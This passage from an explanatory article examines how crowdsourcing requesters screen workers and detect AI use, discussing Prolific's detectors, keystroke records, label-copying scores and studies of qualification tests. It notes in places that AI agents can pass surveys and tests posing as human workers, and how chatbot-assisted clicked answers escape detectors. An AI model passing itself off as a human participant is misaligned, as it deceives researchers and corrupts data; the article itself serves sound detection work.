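They also criticise Westwood and Samuel Frederick for reporting a rate of AI assistance in a later paper without indicating that they had first used the usual methods to prevent and detect it. They complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the later paper omitted its questionnaire, sampling method and analysis. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's work, rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another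 used to advise the company.

Westwood has a similar complaint about Gordon's team. He told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its findings because Prolific has not made its detector available to outside researchers. He also pointed to the company's financial interest.

Keeping the code for a survey-taking agent or the details of a detector secret is defensible, because publishing either would help people cheat. But the secrecy means everyone else has to trust one side or the other.

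Rothschild and colleagues are right that showing what an agent can do doesn't show how many agents are in use. However, their argument about account histories works best against agents that operate their own accounts. A real worker with a verified identity and a good record already has the history, and only needs to hand the task to an agent. The platform might notice a change in the worker's behaviour, but that is harder than spotting a suspicious new account.

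Westwood's result matters to requesters whichever side is right about surveys as a whole, because a qualification test is a one-off check of the kind a capable agent can pass.

### Asking workers not to use AI

The simplest defence is to ask workers not to use AI. In the second part of their Prolific research, Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summarising task. Some workers saw no request about AI, some saw a request to use their own words, and some saw a direct request not to use AI. The researchers also made copying harder for some workers by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of AI use in each group.

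| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking directly and adding an obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The image obstacle has probably become less effective since 2023 because ordinary chatbots can now read images.

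However, among summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written, those from workers who had seen the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Some of these workers may have been honest but written worse summaries without their usual help.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to complete the survey without AI. None of them showed any of the researchers' warning signs, compared with four of the 50 participants who were not asked. The difference is too small to be strong evidence that the request works, but it takes almost no effort to add.

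It may also deter some commercial agents. In February 2026 the same researchers sent three browser agents to the survey that requested human answers, 30 times each. Claude and Gemini refused every time. Perplexity completed the survey seven times, but each time it selected an option saying that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. These products change quickly, and an agent built for cheating might hide its use of AI.

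Clearer instructions may also help. Stanford GSB reports on a study in which many participants who admitted using AI said they did so when they found the instructions unclear. A confusing qualification test could therefore fail some honest workers and lead others to use a chatbot.

A request needs some enforcement, because workers can ignore it without losing money. The 60 submissions that broke an explicit ban were still paid.

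### Blocking and recording

In Xu and Malkin's experiment on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of the 51 workers still appeared to have used AI even though copy and paste was disabled. Of the 51, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as replying "yes" to an open-ended question, and 13.7% sent no typing data, perhaps because they had altered or disabled the survey's tracking software.

The 27.5% and 83.7% figures aren't comparable, because the researchers had relied on pasting to detect AI use, and once they disabled it they had to judge the responses by other signs. Since blocking pasting removes this evidence, it is usually better to allow pasting in written answers and record it, after telling workers what the software collects.

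Typing records are among the better evidence of AI use. Asher and colleagues flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. They then compared the recorded keystrokes with the final text to see whether the person could have typed it. A requester can show this evidence to a worker who disputes a decision, which is much harder to do with a hunch about writing style. But it doesn't prove AI use, because the worker may have written the answer in another program.

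Switching between browser tabs is a much weaker sign. Xu and Malkin found that a rule based on frequent switching classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would have classified 76.9% correctly, because 153 of the 199 participants in that analysis were not suspected of AI use.

Completion speed is also a doubtful sign of language model use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed workers using language models, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's data, however, the suspected AI users were slower, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that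 AI users finish early.

Many requesters may therefore be punishing workers on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 38.6% had rejected submissions and 29.5% had taken no action against workers. Only five had used automatic text detectors. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to complete it.

### Clicked answers and Prolific's detectors

Prolific offers two detectors, which it calls authenticity checks. One checks free-text answers for chatbot use, based on signs such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific reports that 98.7% of this check's flags are correct and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. The other checks for AI agents, based on signs such as mouse movements and pacing, and works with any type of question.

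In most labelling tasks, a worker can use a language model without being caught by either the free-text check or the agent check. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is the form most labels take. If a worker asks ChatGPT whether a comment is abusive and then clicks "yes", the free-text check has no written answer to examine, and the agent check finds no agent because a person is using the mouse.

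Agents themselves are easier to detect. Gordon compared several methods on the 125 people and 125 agent attempts mentioned above. The last column of the table adds a calculation of how many flagged participants would be agents if agents made up 1% of all participants.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Agents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's agent check | 100% | 0% | 100% |
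| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 2% |

When agents are rare, even a fairly accurate method flags mostly people. With 1,000 participants and ten agents, mouse tracking would catch about nine of the agents and wrongly flag about 40 people. Prolific's own check wrongly flagged no one in the trial, but if it wrongly flagged just 1% of the people in this group, half of the participants it flagged would be human. Requesters should therefore review a flagged participant's work before deciding whether to reject it.

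Prolific credits requesters double the cost of submissions that its agent check flags as "low authenticity". Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advertises this as "twice your money back for any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but a requester gets nothing for an agent that the agent check misses. Prolific also doesn't accept a requester's own evidence, or a flag from the free-text check, as grounds for the credit.

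The guarantee pays in credits rather than cash, and covers only studies that use the agent check with Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia or Prolific's Task Builder. A requester with its own labelling software would not qualify. The guarantee is useful, but it compensates requesters only for agents that Prolific detects.

Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification". This should make it hard to open 20 accounts, so it is a sensible defence against puppet accounts and agents with accounts of their own. But it can't show who is using an account during a given task, or where that person got the answers.

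### Finding workers who copy a model's labels

A requester can sometimes detect copying from the labels alone. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that measures whether a worker contributes anything that a language model doesn't. The requester first has a model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, a worker's score is

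how often they agree with another worker on the same item − how often their labels match on different items.

Suppose a model labels 100 comments "not abusive", but careful people would label 20 of them abusive. Two careful workers agree on every comment, so their agreement rate is 1. One worker's label for one comment matches the other's label for a different comment about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The score is the difference between these two rates, 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

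A worker who copies the model marks all 100 comments as "not abusive". These labels match a careful worker's 80% of the time, whether the requester compares labels for the same comment or for different comments. The copier therefore scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheats, which copied a model's answers, answered at random or nearly always chose the most common label. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers, the method ranked a genuine worker above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older method. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, it led by only one or two percentage points.

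The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the copier, but the requester may not know which model that is. The experiments also used models that are now old. As models' labels become more like people's, the score has less human judgement to detect. Some genuine workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score alone is not enough reason to dismiss a worker.

The method also needs far more labels than a qualification test provides. Workers labelled an average of about 73 items each in one dataset and about 180 in the other. The method therefore belongs in the main task, where it can supplement hidden gold questions.

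### Which jobs to leave to the test

A qualification test can still remove people who guess and show whether an account's answers follow the requester's rules. It may also catch careless chatbot users. Xu and Malkin found that 67.4% of suspected AI users got the multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of the others. They suggest that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

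However, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk, compared with eight of the 153 others, so the gap may mostly reflect the difference between Mechanical Turk and Prolific. It doesn't show that a test would stop someone who also asked the chatbot about the multiple-choice questions.

Before using a qualification test, the requester can give its questions to several current chatbots, a few times each. If the chatbots nearly always pass, the test can't separate workers who use them from honest workers. Questions that trusted workers get right and chatbots get wrong are worth keeping, but the requester needs to retest them whenever a major new model comes out. Trick questions are a poor substitute, since the visual illusions in Prolific's trial wrongly flagged 29% of people.

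How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the labels are for. If the requester only wants to know how many cows are in a photograph, a correct answer from a model is as useful as one from a person. But if a model can do the job that well, it would be cheaper to run it directly and pay people to check the doubtful cases. If the requester wants to know which chatbot reply people prefer, answers copied from a model are useless, however sensible they look, because they don't record what the workers prefer.

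Jobs that need human judgement therefore need checks outside the test. The platform should verify identities and look for AI agents, while the requester records typing and pasting in written answers and checks the labels for copying. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend two-stage recruitment for online studies, similar to the screening job described earlier. For labelling, a longer paid trial would give the requester more behaviour to examine than a ten-question exam.

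For a small team doing valuable work, the requester could also supervise part of the trial over a video call. This would be far too expensive for most five-cent labels, but reasonable for 30 people who will work for months. The requester can then compare each person's supervised labels with their later ones. If someone's labels match a chatbot's much more often once nobody is watching, the requester has good reason to ask how they are doing the work.

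## Whether screening improves the labels, and whom it shuts out

Screened workers usually produced better labels than unscreened ones in the experiments that compared them. But those experiments were small, and some screens removed more good workers than bad ones, so a requester with a large job should check that its own test works.

### How to test a test

The most informative way to check a qualification test is to admit every applicant to a short trial, whatever their test score, and see how well the test predicted their work. Suppose 100 applicants take the test, and each then labels 50 comments whose correct labels the requester knows. If the 60 who passed average 90% accuracy on the comments and the 40 who failed average 65%, the test is clearly useful. But if 12 of those 40 labeled more than 85% of the comments correctly, the test would have excluded 12 accurate workers. At five cents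 a comment, the trial costs $250.

A good test can also seem worthless if the analysis includes only people who passed, because they all scored eight, nine or ten, and differences that small are mostly luck. On a long project, it may be cheaper to admit a random tenth of the people who fail and count each of them ten times in the analysis.

The alternative is to split applicants at random before they see the test, then give it to one half and send the other half straight to the work. This design also captures any deterrent effect, such as the one in the CrowdFlower experiment where merely announcing a test improved the answers. Workers shouldn't choose their group, because people who volunteer for a test are probably more careful anyway.

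With either design, the requester should measure accuracy on held-out gold questions that it didn't use in the test or to remove workers later. A worker who passed by flipping a coin and getting eight out of ten right looks 80% accurate on the test but will get only about half of the new questions right.

The number of workers matters more than the number of labels. Suppose each group has 30 workers who label 50 comments each, and workers' true accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points. The measured difference between the groups could be off by nearly six points in either direction. Treating the 3,000 labels as independent would understate this margin as two and a half points.

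The results should include accuracy, agreement between workers, total cost, and how many people failed the test or gave up. If unscreened workers get 80% of 10,000 five-cent labels right and a $60 test raises that to 90%, a correct label costs about 6.2 cents either way, but the screened labels contain half as many errors.

Many published projects can't show whether their test helped, because every worker took it. *Amazon Mechanical Turk for Subjectivity Word Sense Disambiguation* (Akkaya, Conrad and colleagues, 2010) describes a task in which workers chose which of two sets of dictionary meanings fitted a word in a passage. All 26 workers had first scored at least nine out of ten on a test, which they could retake after four hours. Their labels were 84% to 90% correct, compared with 62% for always choosing each word's more common label. Without an untested group, nobody can tell how much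 the test contributed to that accuracy.

Akkaya and colleagues compared three platform filters among workers who passed the qualification test. Requiring an approval rate above 96%, alone or together with more than 500 approved tasks, made no clear difference to accuracy. Two workers in the least restricted group passed the test but later did so badly that the researchers classed them as spammers.

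### Does a test carry over to other work?

Morinaga and colleagues compared four kinds of screening on two jobs that used photographs from cattle farms. The easy job, with 2,000 images, was to say whether a balloon-like object was visible behind a cow. The hard job, with 1,085 images, was to decide whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, to choose one of four labels based on the number of cows and how much of them was hidden.

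Each job had its own test, and the researchers tried both tests on both jobs. They also tried Master status and no filter. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers combined their answers in a vote that gave more weight to workers who seemed more reliable. The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels, with the number of workers in brackets.

| Screening | Easy job | Hard job |
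|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% (194) | 64.5% (40) |
| Master status | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |
| Easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |

The hard test gave the best results on both jobs. On the easy job, it cut wrong labels from about 174 to 72 and did better than the test designed for that job. The easy test also improved results on the hard job. A test designed for one task can therefore improve results on another, at least when the two are closely related.

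The researchers suggest that the tests may have measured how diligently people work rather than a specific skill. Another reason is probably that guessers were far less likely to pass the hard test.

Masters did well on the easy job but worse than unscreened workers on the hard one. They may have been careful but misunderstood the labels for partly hidden cows, since nobody had tested them on those. If most of them made the same mistake, voting would not have corrected it.

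These results come from very few people. The 16 workers who passed the hard test and did the easy job supplied about 375 labels each, so replacing two or three of them might have changed the result noticeably. The paper reports that every screened group differed from the unscreened one at p < 0.01, but its chi-square test doesn't account for the same workers labelling many images. The smallest gap, between 91.3% and 93.2%, would give a p-value of about 0.02 even if all the images were independent. The paper also doesn't report how many people failed each test, so readers can't weigh the improvement against the number of workers excluded.

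### Screening, training and bonuses

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) found that a test could help even when it had little to do with the job. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Adam's summary for a university course, describes their experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers estimated how many people were in a picture, rated how positive tweets were, picked the word that didn't belong in a group of five, and judged whether tweets about world events were credible.

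The researchers screened some workers with a reading comprehension test. They showed others examples and required them to label some practice items correctly before starting. Some workers could also earn double pay if their answer matched the majority's.

Screening and training generally improved the labels, while the bonus had the least effect. Combining all three gave the best results on the picture and tweet-rating jobs, but adding the bonus to screening or training made no statistically clear difference. Among workers who were neither screened nor trained, those offered the bonus did worse on all three jobs in the first experiment.

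The training was partly a test, because people who couldn't label the practice items correctly didn't get in, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from teaching. The bonus also rewarded workers for guessing other people's answers, which may be wrong.

A platform filter requiring a 95% approval rate and 100 tasks did worse than no filter on those three jobs. Adam wonders whether new workers try harder because the work is still exciting, though the difference might also be due to chance.

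### Workers who agree and are still wrong

Agreement among the workers a test admits can be a misleading measure of the test, though requesters who have no answer key often rely on it. If workers each get 90% of yes/no questions right and their mistakes are independent, two of them will agree on about 82% of the questions. If all the workers misread a rule and get the same 20% of questions wrong, they will agree on every question but be only 80% accurate.

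Something like this may have happened in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), by Zhang, Mille and colleagues, who are not the Zhang team that developed the method for detecting copied labels. They wanted workers to judge machine-written summaries of news articles, and started with 200 people in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification test began with training on six criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article. Applicants put the instructions into their own words, then judged three summaries by answering yes or no for each criterion. To pass, they had to answer an attention check correctly and differ from the researchers' answers at most once.

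People who passed were invited to a trial of about an hour, in which they rated how well 40 summaries captured the important information. They only had to finish it, whatever ratings they gave. The last step was 30 tasks in which workers compared summaries with a reference summary and rated how much of the information in one also appeared in the other.

| Step | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification test | 200 |
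| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake in the test | 26 |
| Finished the trial | 12 |
| Finished the last job within a week | 8 |

Seven of the 26 workers who passed the test never started the trial, and another seven quit partway. One of the 12 who finished submitted most of the tasks in less time than people usually need to read the articles.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict. On the last job, alpha was 0.534 among the eight remaining workers and 0.080 among 276 workers who met the same platform filter but hadn't taken the test. Screening may not explain the whole difference, because the tested workers had also received training and done 30 tasks each, while the others did about two each.

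Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch scored 0.513, almost as high as the tested group's score. The researchers also filtered the unscreened data afterwards with a statistical program that identifies reliable workers. This raised alpha to 0.380 but dropped about four-fifths of the workers, who had already been paid.

The researchers then compared 50 ratings with experts' judgements. The correlation was only 0.03 for the tested workers and 0.08 for the CloudResearch group, compared with 0.83 for the language model GPT-4. The margins of error are very wide, from −0.61 to 0.65 for the tested workers, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't tell how well the workers matched the experts.

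The margins may be wider than necessary, since a range that wide is typical of about ten ratings. Fifty independent ratings would give a range of roughly −0.25 to 0.31. The 50 ratings came from only 30 tasks, so they weren't fully independent, but they still suggest that the workers' accuracy was poor.

In one example, the reference summary was about how rare it is for a chief executive to avoid the press. The summary to be rated was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Workers rated how much of its information was in the reference, from 1 (almost none) to 5 (all of it). The experts' median rating was 1, but the tested workers and the CloudResearch group both had a median of 5. These two groups' ratings were also correlated, so many of the workers may have misunderstood the question in the same way.

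Experts don't always provide a reliable standard. When three researchers took the trial on important information, their alpha was 0.201, compared with 0.396 for the workers. It would be hard to write a fair answer key for a question experts agree on so little. On the last job, the experts' alpha was 0.52, so their median is a more reasonable standard there.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their screening at $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who finished the trial. Divided among the eight who finished the last job, that is about $64 each. The test was cheap partly because workers were paid only $2 an hour to take it. At $8 an hour, with the same percentage fee, screening would have cost about $113 for each of the 12 workers.

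A requester who wants accurate labels should put gold questions in the trial and score them. The paper recommends a similar correctness check. For this job, the requester could also consider whether a language model could do most of the labeling.

### Turning away people who could have learned

Of the 200 people who took the summary test, 112 passed the attention check but made more than one mistake. Some of them might have done well after a short explanation. *POQue* used no qualification test because one might have excluded such people.

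The researchers still required 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They then read the first 10 to 30 answers from each worker, explained any mistakes and paid a bonus for the time spent discussing them. 163 workers contributed to the dataset. The researchers removed another 26, of whom 10 showed obvious bad faith and 16 seemed sincere but didn't follow the instructions even after repeated feedback.

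The argument for feedback is fairly strong. Akkaya and colleagues gave their workers no feedback and found no sign that practice made them more accurate. The workers who outlined parts of images soon overcame their early problems once they got feedback.

*POQue* had no tested group for comparison, so it can't show how many good workers a test would have excluded. Its approach also takes a lot of time. Reading 10 to 30 answers from each of the 189 people would mean checking 1,890 to 5,670 answers, for a dataset of fewer than 7,800. That may be reasonable for written answers that cost 50 cents each, but not for five-cent labels.

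The finished work was good but uneven. Other workers reviewed 1,545 of the answers, of which 1,196 (77%) averaged at least 3 out of 5 on every part of the review.

For a large job, the requester can save time by offering feedback and a retake only to people who narrowly fail, such as those who score six or seven out of ten.

### A screen that made the data worse

A screen that looks sensible can go badly wrong, as a study of political polls shows. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. People sign up for opt-in polls themselves, often to earn small rewards, and some don't care whether their answers are true.

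Pew let all 11,114 participants finish a survey in November 2024, then calculated what would have happened if it had used each of three screens:

- **Trap questions.** Participants said whether they had done four things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using "Fizzypress", an invented social network. The screen removed anyone who answered yes to at least one.
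- **Sentry.** This is CloudResearch's automatic screening system, which asks a few questions and checks for signs of fraud in a person's device, location and browser.
- **Voter-file matching.** This screen kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a database of registered voters.

One in ten participants claimed to have visited the space station.

| | No screen | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file matching |
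|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of the order of the answers | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

The last row measures how much more often people chose an answer when it appeared first. Order should hardly matter to people who read carefully.

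Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed good participants. About half of the sample refused to give a name and address. Only 3% of those who refused answered yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus participants also gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own. A requester who asks applicants for personal information may lose careful people in the same way.

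The other two screens helped about equally, although Sentry removed about 3,400 more people than the trap questions did. Many of those people may have been genuine. Sentry did slightly better on written answers, but its screening includes a written question, so that comparison favours it.

However, every screen made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate. Donald Trump won by about two points. The unscreened sample had him tied with Kamala Harris, while the screened samples had Harris ahead by three to seven points. Mercer explains that the genuine participants included too many Harris supporters, and that bogus participants had offset this error because many of them said they had voted for Trump, perhaps because he had won.

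Workers who miss 50 abusive comments and wrongly mark 50 harmless ones as abusive will still get the total number of abusive comments right. A requester should therefore check labels against gold questions one by one, rather than checking only whether the overall share of abusive comments looks plausible.

Pew's percentages are not a good guide to how many people a labelling test should reject. Its participants came from a survey marketplace, where answering yes can help someone qualify for more surveys. A poll also needs a sample that resembles the public, which doesn't matter for a labelling task such as counting cows. Screening may be more valuable for labelling, because one bad worker can do much more damage there than in a poll.

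The study's design is easier to copy. Pew admitted everybody, recorded whom each screen would have removed, and compared the data before and after removing those people. A requester can do the same in a paid trial and get a clearer result by using gold questions instead of indirect signs of quality.

### Keeping honest disagreement

Polls most closely resemble labelling jobs that ask for opinions, such as whether a joke is offensive. In these jobs, a qualification test can screen out workers who honestly disagree along with those who do bad work.

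Suppose 70% of people find a certain kind of joke offensive and 30% don't. A requester who shares the majority view writes a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight, and four of the questions use such jokes. An attentive worker from the minority will score six and fail. Everyone the requester admits will call the jokes offensive. Agreement between pairs of workers on these jokes will rise from 58% to 100%, which may look like an improvement, but the labels will no longer show what the public thinks.

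A test can change the sample even when none of its questions ask for an opinion. If a fifth of capable applicants speak English as a second language, and 60% of them pass a wordy test compared with 93% of the others, their share of the admitted workers falls from 20% to about 14%. Majority voting makes the effect larger. If three randomly chosen workers label each comment, the chance that second-language speakers make up the majority falls by about half, from 10.4% to 5.3%.

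To check for care without testing opinions, the requester might show applicants this comment:

"Nobody over 75 should drive. My gran failed her eye test twice and she still takes the car to church."

| Question | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| Who failed an eye test? | The writer's grandmother |
| Whom does the writer want to stop driving? | People over 75 |
| Is the comment offensive? | Accept any answer |
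| Which words affected your decision most? | Accept any words from the comment |

People can get full marks whether they think the comment insults older people or gives sensible advice. Someone who answers at random will probably miss the factual questions, especially if the wrong options include other people and groups that could plausibly appear in the comment.

Asking later whether the same comment is acceptable can help identify people who say yes to everything. But a thoughtful person might find a comment both mildly offensive and acceptable, so one apparent contradiction shouldn't be enough to fail anyone.

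Factual questions can still favour some groups, such as fluent readers or people who know a particular dialect. The requester can ask applicants optional questions about their age, region and first language, then compare pass rates between groups. If one group does much worse, its members' wrong answers may reveal a badly worded question. If the wording is fine, the requester can invite more people from that group to take the test.

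Pollsters also correct for underrepresented groups by giving some people's answers more weight. Mercer weighted each screened sample to match the American population on characteristics such as age, sex, education and race. A requester can weight workers' answers in a similar way, but weighting can't restore an opinion that the test has removed completely. If the test screens out every young worker who doesn't find a joke offensive, counting the remaining young workers twice won't recover that opinion.

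For opinion-based jobs, the requester should also keep each worker's label, not only the majority answer. Anyone who later uses the data may need to distinguish a comment that three out of five workers found offensive from one that all five did.
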